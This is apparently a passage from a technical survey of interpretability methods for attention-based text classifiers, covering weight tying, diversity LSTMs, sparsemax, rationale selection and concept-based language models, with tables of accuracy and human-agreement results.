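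| Collection | Ordinary LSTM | Tying | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Each method made the predictions depend much more on the weights and lowered scores by at most 2.7 points. Simply attaching the embedding to the contextualised vector had much less effect on most datasets, presumably because the classifier could still use the contextualised part.

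Tutek and Šnajder also calculated the prediction the model would make if a single word had all the weight (the projection $z$). In the ordinary model for AG News, the average probability of the predicted class was 0.89, so almost any word's vector was enough to give the answer. A heat map of this model's weights can therefore highlight almost any word with little difference to the prediction. With tying, the average fell to 0.62, because the vectors of neutral words moved closer to the decision boundary.

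Tutek and Šnajder shuffled weights instead of deleting words, so these results show that the weights matter more to the prediction, but not that the weight on "delicious" measures that word's effect. They write that their changes are not enough for reliable explanations. The benefit was also less consistent in preliminary tests with two or three LSTM layers.

Mohankumar and colleagues aimed to make the vectors within a text less similar to one another. Their "diversity" LSTM adds the vectors' average similarity to the training loss. A stricter "orthogonal" LSTM removes the part of each new vector that points in the average direction of the earlier ones. If that direction is (1, 0), a new vector of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1).

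These models did better in the removal and shuffling tests described earlier. Their weights also look more sensible. On Yelp reviews, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention weight in an ordinary LSTM and 3.1% in the diversity version. Annotators preferred the diversity version's heat maps for 72% of Yelp reviews and 99% of simple question-answering examples, which is evidence only that the weights are plausible.

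The loss in accuracy depends on the task. The diversity LSTM never lost more than 2.5 points on the eight text classification collections, and it gained 1.6 on anemia. But on questions about CNN news articles, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2%, and the orthogonal version reached only 54.3%. Some answers may require combining information from several places in the article, and similar vectors may be a side effect of doing that well.

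Making vectors dissimilar doesn't ensure that each one represents its own word. In principle, a network could store the information about "delicious" at the next comma and still have very different vectors. Tying penalises this directly, so the theoretical case for it is stronger. However, the two groups of researchers used different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### Sparse attention

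A softmax gives every unit some weight, which makes a heat map of a long history hard to interpret. Sparse attention replaces the softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. The best-known one, sparsemax, chooses the non-negative weights that add up to 1 and lie closest to the relevance scores $r$:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(r) = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{p}\, \lVert p - r \rVert^2$$

In practice, this means subtracting the same number from all the scores and replacing any negative results with zero. The three restaurant sentences had scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Subtracting about 0.945 gives weights of 0.85, 0.15 and 0, whereas the softmax gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

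Sparsemax works well for the history with ten posts about sleepless nights, each with a relevance score of 3, and 90 posts with a score of 0. Softmax gives 31% of the weight to the 90 irrelevant posts, while sparsemax gives the ten posts 10% each and the rest nothing. Deleting a unit with a sparsemax weight of zero also leaves all the other weights unchanged, so in a model without an encoder, deleting it does not change the prediction.

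With an encoder, that guarantee no longer holds, because the deleted word may have influenced the other vectors. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews. The rank correlation between attention weights and the gradient-based importance of the contextualised vectors rose from 0.77 with softmax to 0.98 with sparsemax. Part of this rise is automatic, since a vector with a weight of zero can't affect the output. But the correlation with the importance of the words fell, from 0.36 to 0.31 when importance was measured by gradients and from 0.31 to 0.25 when it was measured by leave-one-out.

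Meister and colleagues find no good reason yet to believe that sparse attention makes models more interpretable, and conclude that it may make them less so. They suspect that when a model has fewer positions to draw on, it stores more information from other words in each one. The evidence that sparsity does harm is weaker than the evidence against a general benefit. Across two types of model, three collections and two measures of importance, the correlation between attention weights and the importance of the input words fell in seven cases and rose in five. In the LSTM for SST, it rose from 0.25 to 0.45 when importance was measured by gradients.

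Sparse weights still omit the projection. In the restaurant review, sparsemax would make the heat map simpler but more misleading, because it raises the pasta sentence's weight from 0.6 to 0.85 even though that sentence contributes only about 0.08, compared with 0.31 for the waiter sentence.

### Showing the classifier only the selected text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, go further than sparse attention by removing the unselected words before the classifier runs. One network, the selector, decides for every word whether to keep it ($q_t = 1$) or not ($q_t = 0$). A separate network then makes the prediction $\hat{y}$ from the kept words alone. Training minimises the expected value of

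$$\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t q_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |q_t - q_{t-1}|$$

where $y$ is the correct rating. The middle term penalises long selections and the last one scattered selections. In a ten-word text, keeping words 3 to 5 involves two switches between keeping and dropping. Keeping words 2, 5 and 8 also selects three words but involves six switches.

Lei and colleagues used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence described. The table shows the percentage of each method's selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Each method selected about the same number of words.

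| Aspect | Share of text selected | Top attention weights | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13–14% | 80.6 | 96.3 |
| Smell | 7% | 88.4 | 95.1 |
| Palate | 7% | 65.3 | 80.2 |

This measures agreement with people, and it depended on careful preparation of the data. A reviewer who likes a beer's smell usually likes its look too, so on ordinary reviews the selector might well have chosen praise for the smell to predict the rating for appearance. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

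The loss of accuracy can be small. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), Lei and colleagues' method performed about as well as a model that used the full text, while usually keeping no more than 30% of it. Training is the greater problem. The choice to keep or drop a word has no gradient, so training relies on sampling random selections and reinforcing the ones that work. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points out that results can vary a lot because there are so many possible selections. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also notes that it is difficult to train the selection and prediction networks together from document labels alone, and lists separating the two steps as one remedy.

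Hard selection still has the weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with selection by position. The selector processes the whole text, so its choice of what to pass to the classifier can encode the answer. In a personal history, it might select a sad post only when the rest of the history suggests depression, and a post about football otherwise. The explanation for a flagged user would then show one sad post, although the decision depended on hundreds of posts that the classifier never received.

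A removal test can reveal this problem only if it reruns the selector as well as the classifier. Deleting unselected posts would then change the selection and flip the prediction.

### Interpretable language models in 2025 and 2026

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies similar ideas to large transformers. It trains an existing model further with a penalty on attention connections, while requiring that the model predict text as well as before. The computation for a given task then concentrates in a few attention heads and connections. Unlike sparse pooling, this removes connections through which a transformer mixes words, so it addresses the problem that Meister and colleagues identified. The paper warns that the resulting circuits are not complete explanations of the model's behaviour. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists the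 need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

The language model Steerling-8B, from Madsen and colleagues, is closer to RETAIN. Before its output layer, it represents the text through named concepts from a library of more than 33,000, plus a remainder for everything else. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. The added layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. Across training budgets that differed by a factor of about a thousand, the loss in performance stayed small and didn't grow with scale.

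As in RETAIN, the split is exact only at the end. It can show that the concept of sadness contributed to an output, but the strength of that concept depends on the whole text. Finding which posts were responsible takes another attribution step, and the model's training on masked text helps with this.

### Using these designs at both levels

RETAIN is the only one of the text and record classifiers above that was built for two levels. The others were flat, so their results may not carry over to sentences or posts.

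RETAIN would need changes to work on text. It represents a clinic visit by adding up the visit's codes, which is reasonable because their order hardly matters. But adding up word embeddings would give "good, not cheap" and "cheap, not good" the same vector. A developer could encode each post with BERT and use RETAIN's method only to combine the posts. The score would still split exactly into contributions from each post, but no longer into contributions from each word.

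Task scaling works only for words, because it learns a score for each vocabulary entry, and most posts occur only once. Tying is easier to transfer to the sentence level. In the original HAN, a sentence vector and its contextualised version both have 100 numbers, so a penalty on the distance between them needs no other change. At the word level, the embeddings have 200 numbers and the contextualised vectors have 100, so one would have to change size. Tutek and Šnajder enlarged their LSTM for the same reason.

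Forcing vectors to be dissimilar seems less suitable for personal histories. Ten posts about sleepless nights should have similar vectors, and a penalty on similarity would tend to exaggerate the differences between them.

Hard selection works well for sentences and posts because a whole sentence or post is easier to read than scattered words. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite a 2021 study by Chalkidis and colleagues in which a model selects whole paragraphs from human rights cases. Zhang and colleagues' depression system also selects posts before classifying them, but it uses a fixed rule based on a clinical questionnaire. This rule is easier to check than a trained selector because a reviewer can see which symptom each post resembles. However, it may filter out evidence that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

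The simplest option is to leave out the upper encoder, as Amini and Kosseim did. Deleting a post then changes the other weights only by rescaling them. But the model can't use the order of the posts or use one post to interpret another. Serrano and Smith's hierarchical models were less accurate without encoders. The loss of accuracy could be larger when screening someone's posts over several years, since a lasting change in mood may show only in their sequence.
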